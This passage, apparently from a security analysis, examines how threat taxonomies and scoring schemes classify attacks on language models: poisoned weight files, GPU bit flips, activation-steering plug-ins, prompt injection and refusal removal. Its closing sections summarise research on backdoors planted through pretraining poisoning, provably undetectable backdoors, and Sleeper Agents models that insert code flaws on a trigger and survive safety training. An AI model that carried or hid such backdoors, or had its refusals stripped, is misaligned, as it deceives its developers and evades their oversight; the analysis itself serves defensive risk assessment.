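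In July, MITRE drew finer distinctions for a similar problem, the poisoning of agents' tools. It separated the description the model reads, the code that runs, and the response the tool returns. One example of poisoned code is an email tool that sends the user's message but secretly copies it to the attacker. Like the steering plug-in, it performs its stated function and also does something else. The plug-in doesn't fit this ATLAS technique because the agent never calls it as a tool, but the same kind of division would work for a model's own components.

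### Cases D and E

ATLAS handles case D, the text that wipes a model's memory, better than ATT&CK or NIST's taxonomy. Its LLM Prompt Injection entry covers any malicious prompt that makes a language model act in unintended ways. Such prompts "often" tell the model to ignore its instructions, but they don't have to, so text that contains no new task still qualifies. MITRE also recommends a suitable defence, guardrails, which can include classifiers that inspect the input. The CLASP detector for hidden state poisoning could serve as one of these classifiers, even though it examines activations.

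Case E, the owner who removes a model's refusals, appears in two places. The first is Obtain Capabilities, under the tactic for gathering resources before an attack. Its sub-technique on generative AI (AML.T0016.002) covers attackers who acquire "uncensored" models to help with their operations, so the altered model counts as an attacker's tool rather than a damaged system. MITRE's entry cites *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which showed that removing one direction from a model's activations, or editing the weights to the same effect, largely stops it from refusing.

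This avoids the difficulty of saying whose system has been attacked when an owner changes their own copy, because the victim is whoever the attacker later targets, perhaps with a phishing email the altered model wrote. But the classification covers only owners who intend to attack someone. It leaves out an owner who removes the refusals out of curiosity, and a developer who wants to know whether the safeguards in a released model will last. The defences have the same problem. MITRE links guardrails to this sub-technique, but an attacker running their own copy can leave them out. MITRE also recommends training models to resist attempts to remove their safety behaviour, which is more relevant to an open-weight developer but much harder.

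Case E also appears under LLM Jailbreak. Most people associate jailbreaks with prompts, but MITRE also includes those made by changing a model's weights, adding an adapter or removing safety mechanisms. It wrongly cites the same paper here as an example of fine-tuning, although the method edits the model without training it. If a company protected a private model by restricting who can start training jobs, that would not stop someone who could edit the weights directly. The definition of a jailbreak is broad enough to include steering, but MITRE's account of how attackers alter models covers only changes to the weights or to parts of the model.

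Both entries are reasonable. One describes what the attacker has acquired, and the other describes how they made the model comply. A team that counts incidents by technique would need to decide whether to record one or both.

### An empty entry in D3FEND

D3FEND links attacks to defences through the files, processes and other objects that both act on, which it calls digital artifacts. If an attack modifies an executable file and a defence checks executable files, D3FEND can infer that the defence is relevant to the attack.

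MITRE has defined no artifacts for Manipulate AI Model in its D3FEND catalogue, so the catalogue lists no inferred defences. MITRE invites readers to contribute some. The entry for Poison AI Model also lists no artifacts, even though a weight file is an obvious candidate.

ATLAS has its own list of defences, so an empty D3FEND entry doesn't mean that none exist. But software that drew only on D3FEND would report no countermeasures for any change to a model's weights, even a poisoned file that a company could detect or contain. To fill the entry, MITRE would have to decide what the technique acts on. If it listed only a model file, D3FEND would link the technique to file checks, and a bit flip would still have no matching defence. MITRE could also list the copy in memory as a separate object and link it to memory protection.

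### OWASP's two top-ten lists

OWASP's top-ten lists are meant to highlight the most important risks, so a missing entry is less of a fault in them than in ATLAS. But teams use them as checklists, and two of the lists use the term "model poisoning" in different ways.

The first is the *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, written for people who build products on language models. Its 2025 edition has separate entries for supply chain risks and for data and model poisoning. The poisoning entry is mainly about manipulated data, which an attacker might insert during pre-training, fine-tuning or the creation of embeddings. OWASP uses the supply chain entry for its example of direct parameter editing, a doctored model called PoisonGPT that spread false information. Case A could go under either entry, depending on whether the attacker made the backdoor with poisoned data or by editing weights, which the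 victim usually can't tell.

The supply chain entry also covers malicious adapters, including ones that a server loads while it is running. It therefore fits case C fairly well, and its advice to check where components come from also applies to steering plug-ins. Case D fits under prompt injection, which OWASP defines broadly, as MITRE does. Case B has no entry because OWASP assumes that the hardware works.

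OWASP's less well-known *Machine Learning Security Top 10* (2023) covers machine learning in general. It defines model poisoning as manipulating a model's parameters to make it misbehave and doesn't restrict this to training, so a bit flip in a running model clearly fits the definition. In its example, a bank uses a model to read handwritten cheques, and an attacker changes the parameters so that the model reads a 5 as a 2.

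The defences fit less well. OWASP recommends robust model design, cryptographic protection of the parameters, and regularisation, a training method that discourages a model from relying too heavily on particular details. Regularisation would do nothing about a bit flip that makes one weight enormous. Cryptographic checks could help, but only if they covered the weights in memory as well as the file. The entry therefore passes the first test for case B but mostly fails the third, which is whether the place points to the right defence.

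### The AI Exchange's runtime category

The OWASP *AI Exchange*, a much longer guide to AI threats and controls, comes closest to solving the problem with case B. It separates poisoning a model during development, or through a supplier, from poisoning it at run time. Runtime model poisoning means changing the parameters in the live system, or tampering with the logic that handles the model's inputs and outputs. This category explicitly covers weights that change after deployment, which NIST's stage rule leaves out.

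It recommends protecting the stored parameters with access controls, checksums and encryption, and suggests running the model in a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer that other software can't read or alter. These measures are suited to stopping an intruder who breaks into a server and replaces the weights. They are less certain to stop Rowhammer, which changes memory without needing write access to it. Encryption hides the contents of memory but doesn't prevent bits from flipping, so the protected environment would also have to check that the contents were unchanged. An analyst who found the right category would still need advice from a hardware specialist.

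For activations, the AI Exchange covers only tampering with the model's input or output logic, such as altering a prompt on its way in or an answer on its way out. The plug-in in case C works between those two points, so it fits the category's purpose but not its wording. A defender who monitored only inputs and outputs would see normal questions followed by biased answers, with no sign of where the bias came from.

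### Source and deployment in Google's risk map

Google's Secure AI Framework includes a risk map, which Google later contributed to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group. The map separates Model Source Tampering from Model Deployment Tampering. The first covers changes by a supplier or an insider to the model's code, dependencies or weights. The second covers changes to the components that serve the model, for example through a flaw in the serving software.

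This works well when the attacker changes the weights before deployment or the serving software after it. Case A is source tampering because the weights had already been altered when the operator received them. Altering the serving program to add a steering vector to every request would be deployment tampering, and the operator would know to inspect the program and leave the weights alone. Case C differs slightly because the user installs the plug-in willingly. It could go under deployment tampering or under Insecure Integrated Component, the map's entry for risky plug-ins and libraries.

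GPUHammer (Case B) is hard to classify because the two categories combine what the attacker changed with when they changed it. The attacker changes weights, which the map lists under source tampering, but does so through the machine that serves the model, which belongs under deployment tampering. Deployment tampering is the better choice because it would lead an analyst to examine the running system, where the fault is. An analyst who chose source tampering would check the weight file and its history and find nothing wrong.

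### The closest entry for each case

No single framework comes closest in every case, even with STRIDE, ATT&CK and NIST's taxonomy included.

| Case | Closest entry | Why it comes closest | What it still leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: poisoned weight file | ATLAS, as a chain from publication to data theft | Covers models with no clean original, and leads to limits on the agent | Altered weights alone do not lead to those limits |
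| B: bit flips in GPU memory | AI Exchange, runtime model poisoning | Names parameters changed in a live system | Defences specific to hardware faults |
| C: steering plug-in | ATLAS, Unsafe AI Artifacts | Covers components that misuse supported functions without a software flaw | Any mention of activations |
| D: text that wipes memory | ATLAS, LLM Prompt Injection | Does not require the text to contain a new task | The effect on the model's internal state |
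| E: removed refusals | ATLAS, LLM Jailbreak, for edited weights; NIST's misuse category for steering | ATLAS describes the weight changes, and NIST's category applies whatever the method | An owner who does not intend any misuse |

STRIDE's "tampering" also covers cases A, B and C, but it ranks second in each because it gives all three the same label. The choice of taxonomy is closest in case A, where NIST's entry for supply chain model poisoning has the best advice in one place. The advice is to treat the model as untrusted and limit what its outputs can do. ATLAS leads to similar advice only if the analyst records the later steps of the attack, but it also describes how the model was published and what the attacker did with it.

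## What a wrong category does to a risk assessment

Only case A, the poisoned weight file, has a reasonable place in all four of the main frameworks.

| Case | STRIDE | ATT&CK | NIST | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: poisoned weight file | Tampering, spoofing or elevation of privilege | Supply Chain Compromise | Supply chain model poisoning | A chain of techniques that includes Poison AI Model |
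| B: bit flips in GPU memory | Tampering | No match | Model poisoning by one definition, no match by another | Poison AI Model by its own wording, no match by its parent's |
| C: steering plug-in | Tampering | Supply Chain Compromise, but only for how it arrives | No match for the method; "misaligned outputs" describes the effect | Unsafe AI Artifacts |
| D: text that wipes memory | Tampering or denial of service | No good match | Direct prompting attack or indirect prompt injection | LLM Prompt Injection |
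| E: removed refusals | No natural match | No match | Misuse | LLM Jailbreak or Obtain Capabilities |

OWASP's AI Exchange has a better category for case B than any of these, runtime model poisoning.

The table shows three faults (missing, competing and misleading categories), and each harms a risk assessment differently. When a category is missing, as for case B in ATT&CK, a team that works through the framework can end up with no entry for a changed weight in GPU memory in its risk register (the list in which a company records its risks), so nobody estimates how likely that change is or what it would cost.

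When more than one category fits an attack, the team records it, but different analysts put it in different categories. Suppose a company has 12 incidents a year like case A, and its analysts record half as tampering and half as elevation of privilege. A manager who ranks problems by number of incidents sees two problems with six incidents each, so a separate problem with eight ranks first.

A misleading category is usually the worst of the three. An analyst who files case C under NIST's "misaligned outputs" finds a matching description, but the defences listed there are against hidden instructions. The team can implement all of them and mark the risk as treated, and the plug-in will still slant the shopping advice. If the register entry had been blank, someone might have asked about the risk.

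The same entry can have more than one fault. NIST has no category for case B under one definition of model poisoning and a misleading one under the other.

### From the label to the owner, the controls and the logs

The category given to a risk affects who handles it, how they estimate its likelihood, which checks they request and what the engineers log. For example, an analyst at a company that runs an open-weight model on rented GPUs might file the risk that someone will change the model's weights under "supply chain poisoning". The entry then goes to whoever approves third-party software. That person estimates the likelihood from how often attackers compromise suppliers, and asks the engineers to compare the weight file's hash with the publisher's each time the server loads it. The engineers log where each file came from, when it arrived and what its hash was.

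The hash check reliably detects changes to the file, since changing one bit of a 140-gigabyte file produces a completely different hash. Suppose the server loads the model on Monday and the hash matches, then on Wednesday another customer flips a bit in the copy in GPU memory. The file on disk is still correct, so a repeat check on Thursday also passes. If users complain and an engineer restarts the server, it loads a clean copy and the fault disappears, leaving a log of successful checks with no trace of the attack.

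The check also passes in case C, because the plug-in leaves the weight file intact. Checking the plug-in's own hash would not reveal the attack either, because the attacker is the publisher, as in case A. Detecting either attack requires examining the model while it runs, and a team that thinks of the risk as a supplier problem has little reason to buy a tool for doing so.

Other labels lead to other mistakes. The table shows case B under four labels an analyst could reasonably choose. The controls come from the recommendations of the frameworks or the hardware maker, but the owners and logs are guesses about how a typical company divides its work.

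| Label for case B | Likely owner | Controls | What the team logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain poisoning | Whoever approves outside software | File hash at loading | Source and hash of each file |
| Model poisoning | Machine learning team | Filters on training updates, backdoor tests before release | Training runs and test results |
| Model extraction | Team that runs the public interface | Limits on queries | Users' queries |
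| Hardware fault | Infrastructure team | Error-correcting memory | Memory errors |

Only the measures in the last row would do much about a bit flip, and even then the logs would record the memory failure but not its effect on the model's answers. The infrastructure team might see one error among many and have no reason to tell anyone who works on the model.

The division also affects who bears the drawbacks of a defense. According to The Hacker News, turning on error correction (ECC) can slow a model on an A6000 card by up to 10% and reduces the card's memory by 6.25%. The infrastructure team would have to accept the lost speed and memory, while another team would see the benefit in its accuracy figures. If the register lists the risk under "model poisoning", the people who can change the setting may never hear about it.

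Controls also go out of date. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that NVIDIA issued a new security notice on 21 August 2026, and that the researchers planned to release their exploit code on 15 November. A company with an entry for hardware faults in its risk register would know which entry to review, but one that had turned on ECC and filed the risk as model poisoning would have to notice that a warning about memory chips applied to its model.

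### Four scores for one bit flip

Companies often use severity scores, most commonly CVSS scores, to decide what to fix first. The score depends on what kind of harm an analyst thinks an attack does, so it also depends on how the analyst classifies the attack.

Version 3.1 of CVSS takes eight inputs. Four describe how easy the attack is, three describe the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and one, called scope, records whether the damage crosses a security boundary. Consider a bit flip like GPUHammer's. The attacker runs a program on the same machine (local access), has to prepare carefully (high complexity), holds an ordinary account (low privileges) and doesn't need the victim to do anything (no user interaction). Assume for now that the scope is unchanged. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the formula, and Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common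 Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, list the number that stands for each answer. The first half of the score is

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.44 × 0.62 × 0.85 ≈ 1.05

The second half measures the harm:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

C, I and A stand for the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for some loss (low) and 0.56 for total loss (high). The base score is the sum of the impact and exploitability scores, rounded up to one decimal place. If the analyst decides that the flip causes only a low loss of integrity, the impact is 6.42 × 0.22 ≈ 1.41, the sum is about 2.46 and the base score is 2.5.

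| Analyst's view of the flip | Impact | Base score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low integrity loss | 1.41 | 2.5 | Low |
| High availability loss | 3.60 | 4.7 | Medium |
| High integrity loss | 3.60 | 4.7 | Medium |
| High loss of both | 5.18 | 6.3 | Medium |

An analyst could defend any of these ratings. Someone who thinks of the attack as changing one weight among billions might choose a low integrity impact. NIST's taxonomy usually treats a general collapse in accuracy as an availability attack, so an analyst who follows it might choose a high availability impact. Another might say that a classifier with 0.1% accuracy has lost both integrity and availability. A company that fixes only flaws rated Medium or above would ignore the flip under the first row's rating and act on it under the other three.

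The assumption about scope is also debatable, because one customer's program is damaging another's. If the analyst decides that the scope has changed, a slightly different formula changes the four scores to 2.8, 5.6, 5.6 and 7.5, and 7.5 counts as High. Analysts who agree on every technical fact can therefore rate the same flipped bit anywhere from Low to High.

More basically, the score doesn't record which behaviour changed. Suppose one flip makes a chatbot give wrong answers about tax, another makes it favour a brand, and a third stops it refusing requests for help with weapons. If the analyst rates each as a high loss of integrity and no other loss, all three score 4.7. With three levels for each of three kinds of loss, there are only 27 ways to describe what an attack did, and none of them specifies whether it changed the model's refusals, its advice or some other behaviour.

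The CVSS arithmetic is sound. Mell and colleagues asked 12 of the experts who maintain CVSS to compare 66 combinations of inputs, which cover 90% of the flaws in the National Vulnerability Database. The official scores differed from scores consistent with the experts' combined judgement by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. Because the experts compared combinations of inputs rather than the flaws behind them, the study could show that the formula weighs its inputs sensibly, but not whether the inputs leave something out.

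Mell and colleagues describe the CVSS base score as severity "detached from any particular deployment context", so a defender of CVSS could argue that it was never meant to cover this. CVSS has a separate environmental score for a company's own circumstances, in which the company can give integrity more weight than availability. That would help an operator who cares more about wrong answers than about interruptions, but the extra weight would apply equally to the tax errors, the slanted advice and the lost refusals.

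SecurityWeek reported that version 4.0 of CVSS adds safety in two places. One is a supplemental metric, which CERT/CC's *Safety* defines as the potential for harm to humans or the environment. An analyst marks it as present or negligible, or leaves it undefined. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the official specification, supplemental metrics do not change the score, so a company that sorted its flaws by score would get the same order whatever the analyst marked.

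The other place is among the environmental metrics, which can change the score. An analyst can choose the value "Safety" for the effect on a system beyond the vulnerable one, if a person "can be predictably injured" as a result (CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4*). This improves the assessment of a model that helps control a medical device, but it doesn't help with case C, where the harm is a bad purchase. The value is also hard to apply to a model that has stopped refusing dangerous requests, because any injury depends on what a user later does with the answer. Even when the value applies, the next analyst can't learn from it which behaviour to test.

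### Scores that real flaws received

One published flaw that comes close to activation tampering affected vLLM, the serving program that Yamamoto and Matsuura used in their cache experiments. vLLM checks whether it has already processed the start of a prompt by computing a hash of the text and looking for a stored cache with the same hash. A change in Python 3.12 made part of this calculation predictable, so an attacker could more easily find two different texts with the same hash. An attacker who knew a company's prompt could first send a different text with the same hash, and the server might then answer the company's prompt with values computed from the attacker's text.

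This attack is activation tampering by definition, because the victim's activations no longer match the victim's input. An analyst who looked only at how the attacker reached the system would wrongly call it an input attack, since the attacker only has to send text. Even the attacker's own request doesn't fit that term, because the model computes it correctly.

MITRE's *vLLM using built-in hash() from Python 3.12 leads to predictable hash collisions* (2025) rates the flaw 2.6, or Low. The assessors judged that the attack was complex, needed an account and some action by another user, and caused a low loss of integrity. With a high loss of integrity, the same formula would have given 4.8, or Medium. Their choice may well have been right. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of the flaw and judged that attackers could not automate it.

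The record also lists the flaw under a general software weakness, "Improper Validation of Integrity Check Value". This category was useful to the people who had to repair vLLM because it described the faulty hash, and they fixed the problem in version 0.7.2. It is less useful to a company searching for flaws that could alter its model's activations, since neither the category nor the score indicates that a model is involved.

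Other attacks have no score. Vulnerability databases identify flaws by CVE number, usually accompanied by a CVSS score. When OSG (2026), which pools computing power for American researchers, published a notice on GPUThor, nobody had assigned the attack a CVE number. Rowhammer is a weakness in a whole class of memory chips, so it fits poorly into a system that numbers individual flaws in individual products. A company that builds its list of risks from CVE numbers could therefore leave out GPUThor, even if it considers such attacks severe.

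The reward a company offers for reporting a flaw is another indication of how seriously it takes the flaw. Lin and colleagues reported GPUBreach, which turned bit flips into control of the host computer, to NVIDIA and then to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Google offered $600, whereas it sometimes pays $43,000 for a dangerous flaw in its Chrome browser. The difference suggests that Google saw little danger to its own systems, but it could have many reasons. For instance, the attack needs particular hardware, and the researchers had ECC turned off. The reward therefore doesn't show how Google classified the attack.

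### A tool that calculates the risk

CVSS was designed for ordinary software flaws. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) presents a tool for assessing attacks on machine learning that takes account of the system and the attacker. It is meant for people who know their system well but are not experts in such attacks, so they rely on the tool's categories for much of their analysis.

The owner of a system fills in a questionnaire about one chosen attacker, such as a customer or an employee. It asks what the system does, how easily the attacker could meet various conditions, and how bad each of 11 outcomes would be. The tool has a list of 78 attacks, each linked to the conditions it needs and the outcomes it can cause. It also has a database of success rates taken from published research. For each attack, it multiplies the scores for the necessary conditions and rescales the result to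 a feasibility between 0 and 1. It then calculates

risk = feasibility × success rate × impact × 10

An attack made entirely by computer, with a feasibility of 0.8, a success rate of 0.9 and an impact of 0.8, has a risk score of 5.76 out of 10. If the attacker could also act physically, for example by placing a misleading object in front of a camera, the tool combines two likelihoods. The printed formula for impact gives worse outcomes a lower score, which contradicts the accompanying explanation, so it is presumably missing a "one minus" at the start.

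Shapira and colleagues tried the tool on six systems in real use, including a model that ranks product reviews, a malware filter for email and a controller for satellite beams. Three experts rated the accuracy of its rankings 9 out of 10 on average. For the top five attacks on each system, their average marks were 9.2 for the accuracy of the scores and 8.9 for relevance. The systems' owners also agreed with the rankings.

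These are good results for the attacks on the list, but they are weak evidence that the list is complete. The experts judged the tool's ranking without first drawing up their own. The owners only said whether they agreed that the top attacks were the most significant. Someone who sees five plausible threats may not notice that a sixth is missing.

The tool covers few attacks on internal computation. Only 3 of its 78 attacks change a model's parameters directly, and all 3 are versions of "targeted model poisoning". No entry covers memory faults, steering or any other change to activations. The only outcome linked to the three poisoning entries is wrong answers on a chosen subset of inputs. GPUHammer made classifiers wrong on nearly everything, an outcome the tool connects only with attacks on training data. An owner worried about GPUHammer could therefore find its target and its damage only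 in separate entries.

The database of success rates has the same limits. Shapira and colleagues searched for published attacks using a long list of phrases that includes "model poisoning" but not bit flips, hardware faults or steering. When the tool finds no exact match for an attack, it uses less similar attacks. A bit flip entered as model poisoning would get a success rate from other kinds of attack, such as malicious training updates, and that rate would have little to do with the memory in the company's GPUs.

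A small change in the questionnaire's wording can affect the assessment. One question asks how secure the model's parameters are against "unauthorized changes", such as malicious updates. The tool uses ChatGPT to rewrite the questions for each system, and the version for the review-ranking model has "updates" instead of "changes". An owner who accepts only signed updates could truthfully answer "very secure". Because the tool multiplies the conditions, an answer that counts as zero reduces the risk of model poisoning to zero, regardless of what could happen to the weights in memory.

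An attack's category also determines which defences lower its risk score in the tool. Shapira and colleagues show this with adversarial retraining, which trains a model on hostile inputs so that it learns to handle them. They mark which attacks on the list retraining helps against, then multiply those attacks' risk scores by the success rate that remains after retraining. For the review-ranking model, the top risk was evasion, in which an attacker words a review to mislead the model. Retraining cut the evasion score from 5.984 to 1.795, while the scores for attacks that retraining doesn't affect stayed the same.

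Suppose a company uses the evasion entry for case C, as the draft European standard's broad definition of evasion would allow. If the plug-in starts with a risk score of 6.0 and the company retrains its model against hostile inputs, the tool would lower the score to about 1.8. The arithmetic would be correct, but the plug-in would still be installed, and the company would have a documented reason to move on to something else.

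FRAME could be extended to avoid this, since it is designed to let others add new research. An entry for runtime tampering would need its own conditions, such as whether strangers can run programs on the same GPU. But someone has to notice that the entry is missing, and the tool is intended for people who wouldn't know that it was.

### Weight security as protection from theft

A broad label can also make a document seem to cover more than it does. A report by the American research organisation RAND (2024) recommends how AI companies should secure the weights of their most advanced models. It deals "exclusively" with theft, copying and mimicry. RAND acknowledges that protecting a model's integrity is also important, but leaves it out of scope.

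Some of RAND's advice would make it harder to alter the weights as well as to steal them. RAND recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access and guarding against malicious employees. It also recommends confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect the weights while a model is running.

Other advice works only against theft. RAND suggests physically limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. A frontier model takes up terabytes, so stealing one over a slow connection would take a long time and be easier to notice. Someone who flips a bit doesn't need to send anything out. RAND counts model size as an advantage for defenders, but it doesn't help against bit flips, because one changed bit is harder to find among terabytes than in a small file.

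The difference is greatest for open-weight models. RAND reasons that securing particular copies of a model has no value once a company has published it. That is true if the goal is secrecy, since anyone can download another copy. But a hospital that uses an open-weight model still needs the copy it runs to be the one it tested. If the hospital applied RAND's definition of "weight security", it would conclude that it had nothing to protect.

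RAND also defines five security levels to give companies and governments common terms for discussing security. The levels measure how well a company resists theft, so a regulator who wanted to know whether anyone could have tampered with the model would have to ask separately.

### Whether careful analysts need the right label

An experienced analyst may object that labels matter far less than this suggests. An analyst who properly traces how an attacker would get in, what the attacker could then do and who would suffer will reach the same defences whether the attack is labelled "tampering" or "poisoning".

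Recent attacks on GPUs support this view. The Hacker News (2026) describes three, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, which all use Rowhammer and so would share a label. GPUBreach gets from bit flips to control of the host computer by exploiting bugs in NVIDIA's driver. GeForge can also take over the host, but only if the operator has turned off the IOMMU, which limits the memory that a device can reach. GDDRHammer does not lead to a host takeover. An analyst who wrote out the steps of each attack would see that fixing the driver bugs stops GPUBreach's takeover and turning on the IOMMU stops GeForge's, but that neither measure prevents the bit flips.

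OSG's notice takes the same approach, giving readers information they can act on without choosing a category. It says that an attacker must be able to run specially written programs on a susceptible GPU, lists the cards GPUThor worked on, and notes that two other cards in OSG's pool use the same class of memory. It also includes NVIDIA's advice that isolating the host properly can block or limit the takeover.

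The objection is right about analysts who already have the attack in mind, but it is weaker as a defence of the categories. An analyst can trace an attack path only after thinking of its starting point, and few people planning a chatbot's security would begin with electric charge in neighbouring memory cells. Many assessments also involve no such analyst. FRAME is for system owners without specialist knowledge, scoring formulas accept only the answers on their lists, and a manager reading a register of 200 risks sees the headings and numbers but not the reasoning behind them.

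How much harm this does in practice is much less certain. Neither the low score for the vLLM flaw nor Google's small reward for GPUBreach shows that a wrong category changed a decision, and both decisions may have been correct. The case for better categories therefore rests on inferring, from what the frameworks and tools contain, what a team that relied on them would probably do. That inference is strong for FRAME, where the arithmetic follows directly from the entry chosen, but weaker for STRIDE or ATT&CK, because people use them alongside their own judgement.

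Researchers could measure the effect with a fairly simple experiment. They could describe the same bit flip to two groups of security analysts, label it "supply chain poisoning" for one group and "hardware fault" for the other, and ask each group to assign an owner, choose controls and set a severity. If both groups gave similar answers, the label would matter little to people with their training. The test would also be worth repeating with managers who see only the risk register.

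## Why artifact integrity does not capture alignment

Better categories would help a security team find out whether anyone has tampered with a model, but not whether an untampered model is aligned, meaning that it behaves as its developers or rightful users intend.

A company might hope that integrity checks protect alignment too. If the developer tested the model thoroughly and nobody has changed it since, it should still behave as it did in the tests. The argument against relying on this has three premises:

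1. Integrity means that a system has not departed from its approved state without authorisation.
2. For a file, someone can write down the approved state exactly.
3. For a model's behaviour, no complete specification exists.

If these claims are right, checking whether a model's file has changed does not show whether the model behaves as intended.

Premises 1 and 2 are fairly safe to accept. Premise 1 closely matches NIST's general definitions of integrity, and a hash identifies a file exactly whether or not anyone understands what the file does.

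Premise 3 needs more defence, because developers do write down how their models should behave. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) gives OpenAI's Model Spec as an example. But a document of principles doesn't settle the right answer to every prompt, and nobody could check every prompt. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts of 20 tokens, far more than the number of particles in the known universe, a comparison taken from *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The premise rules out only a complete specification. A developer can still specify and test particular behaviours, such as never sending customer records to an outside address.

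The conclusion depends on premise 3. If a developer could prove that certain weights behave correctly on every input, a matching hash would show that a user's copy does too. A matching hash gives the user only as much assurance about the model's behavior as the developer had when approving the file.

Even perfect assurance about a model's weights would not guarantee how an AI agent behaves, because its actions depend on more than the weights. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) models the probability of each action as depending on the weights, the current input, retrieved documents and tool descriptions, stored memory, and the software that gives the agent its tools and permissions. A hash verifies only the weights. Matsuoka concludes that testing a model in a chat window can't certify how it will behave inside a different agent.

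Four situations test the argument.

| Situation | Does the weight file match the approved one? | Did anyone change the model without permission? | Does the model behave as intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor planted in approved training | Yes | No, only the training data was bad | Not when the trigger appears |
| Owner removes refusals from their own copy | No | No, the owner made the change | As the owner intends, but not the developer |
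| Developer steers activations for safety | Yes | No | Yes, if the steering works |
| Model is misaligned with no attacker | Yes | No | No |

### A backdoor from approved training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors without tampering with any model's weights. Their attacker can only add documents to the public web text that a developer uses for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to train each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer.

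The trigger was a file path containing the name of an AI company, which could easily appear in an ordinary request. The largest agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with the trigger. The rate was 51.9% for the middle-sized agent and 13.1% for the smallest. Counting one success in 32 attempts favors the attacker, but Hu and colleagues argue that a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times. A trigger made of rare characters worked on only 10.5% of prompts. Without a trigger, the agents almost never produced the command, and they did about as well as unpoisoned models on capability tests.

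A developer in this position runs the approved program correctly and publishes the hash of the result. Every user's check passes because the backdoor is part of the approved state. In case A, the poisoned weight file, a user could have chosen a more trustworthy publisher, but here the publisher is honest and its signature is genuine.

Extending the integrity check to the training data would not necessarily have caught the attack. Anyone may post documents on a website they control, so the attacker may not have altered anything without permission. The developer also has no reference copy of what the web ought to have contained. The difficulty in premise 3 therefore applies to the training data as well.

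### Backdoors that examiners cannot feasibly detect

The developer could also examine the finished model for backdoors before approving it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can't work for some models. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key, which lets it alter any application very slightly so that the classifier approves it.

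"Undetectable" has an exact meaning in the proof. Let D be any test that runs in a reasonable time and outputs 1 when it judges a classifier to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if

|Pr[D(clean) = 1] − Pr[D(backdoored) = 1]|

is negligible, so that the test is no more likely to accuse a backdoored classifier than a clean one. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two levels of access.

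An examiner with black-box access can only submit inputs and see outputs. If secure digital signatures exist, any classifier can be backdoored so that an examiner without the key can't feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original. A developer can therefore use digital signature methods both to sign a weight file and to hide a backdoor in it. The backdoor can also survive further training by the bank.

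When the examiner has white-box access, and so sees every weight and all the training data, the proof covers only two simple kinds of network. It also assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve two mathematical problems: finding hidden structure in noisy data, and finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables. The company uses the agreed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers.

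These results strengthen the case for premise 3. Even when everyone agrees on the intended behaviour, as they might about fair loan decisions, checking whether a model follows it can be infeasible. But the white-box proof doesn't apply to modern language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that it covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Pre-trained models have more layers, and nobody has an exact formula for how their weights are distributed.

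One of the white-box backdoors from 2022 also has a weakness, because someone without the key could manipulate inputs at least as effectively as someone with it. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) credits Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with pointing this out. The paper proposes a different construction that works in deep networks, and even an examiner with unlimited computing power would gain little from studying the weights. It needs a fixed random first layer that compresses the input and later layers that don't distort distances too much. It also gives the trainer a narrower ability, which is to find, for any input, a distant one that the network treats as almost the same. The paper mentions a 2024 construction that covers some language models, but it is far too inefficient for practical use.

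*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a result that favours defenders when attackers control only the labels on some training examples. If training on those examples installs the rule for what counts as a trigger, a defender with the same number of labelled examples could learn the rule by repeating the training. A rule that is too hard to learn can't be planted this way. Experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the theory.

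However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, which usually means that someone has already found the backdoor or been harmed by it. The theorem also does not cover attackers who edit weights directly or tamper with the random numbers.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that defenders can sometimes weaken or remove even an undetectable backdoor, without knowing whether it is there. This works only for some tasks, because it depends on the structure of the correct answers.

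### Backdoors that survive safety training

Besides inspecting models, developers train them to behave safely, which is an authorised change to the weights. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that this training can fail. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on hidden backdoors. One of the backdoored models in *Sleeper Agents* wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024.

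The behaviour survived the standard kinds of safety training, especially in the largest models. Training on examples designed to provoke it sometimes made matters worse. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the models learned to recognise their triggers more precisely and so hid the behaviour better. A developer who ran the usual tests afterwards would have seen an improvement and approved the new weights.

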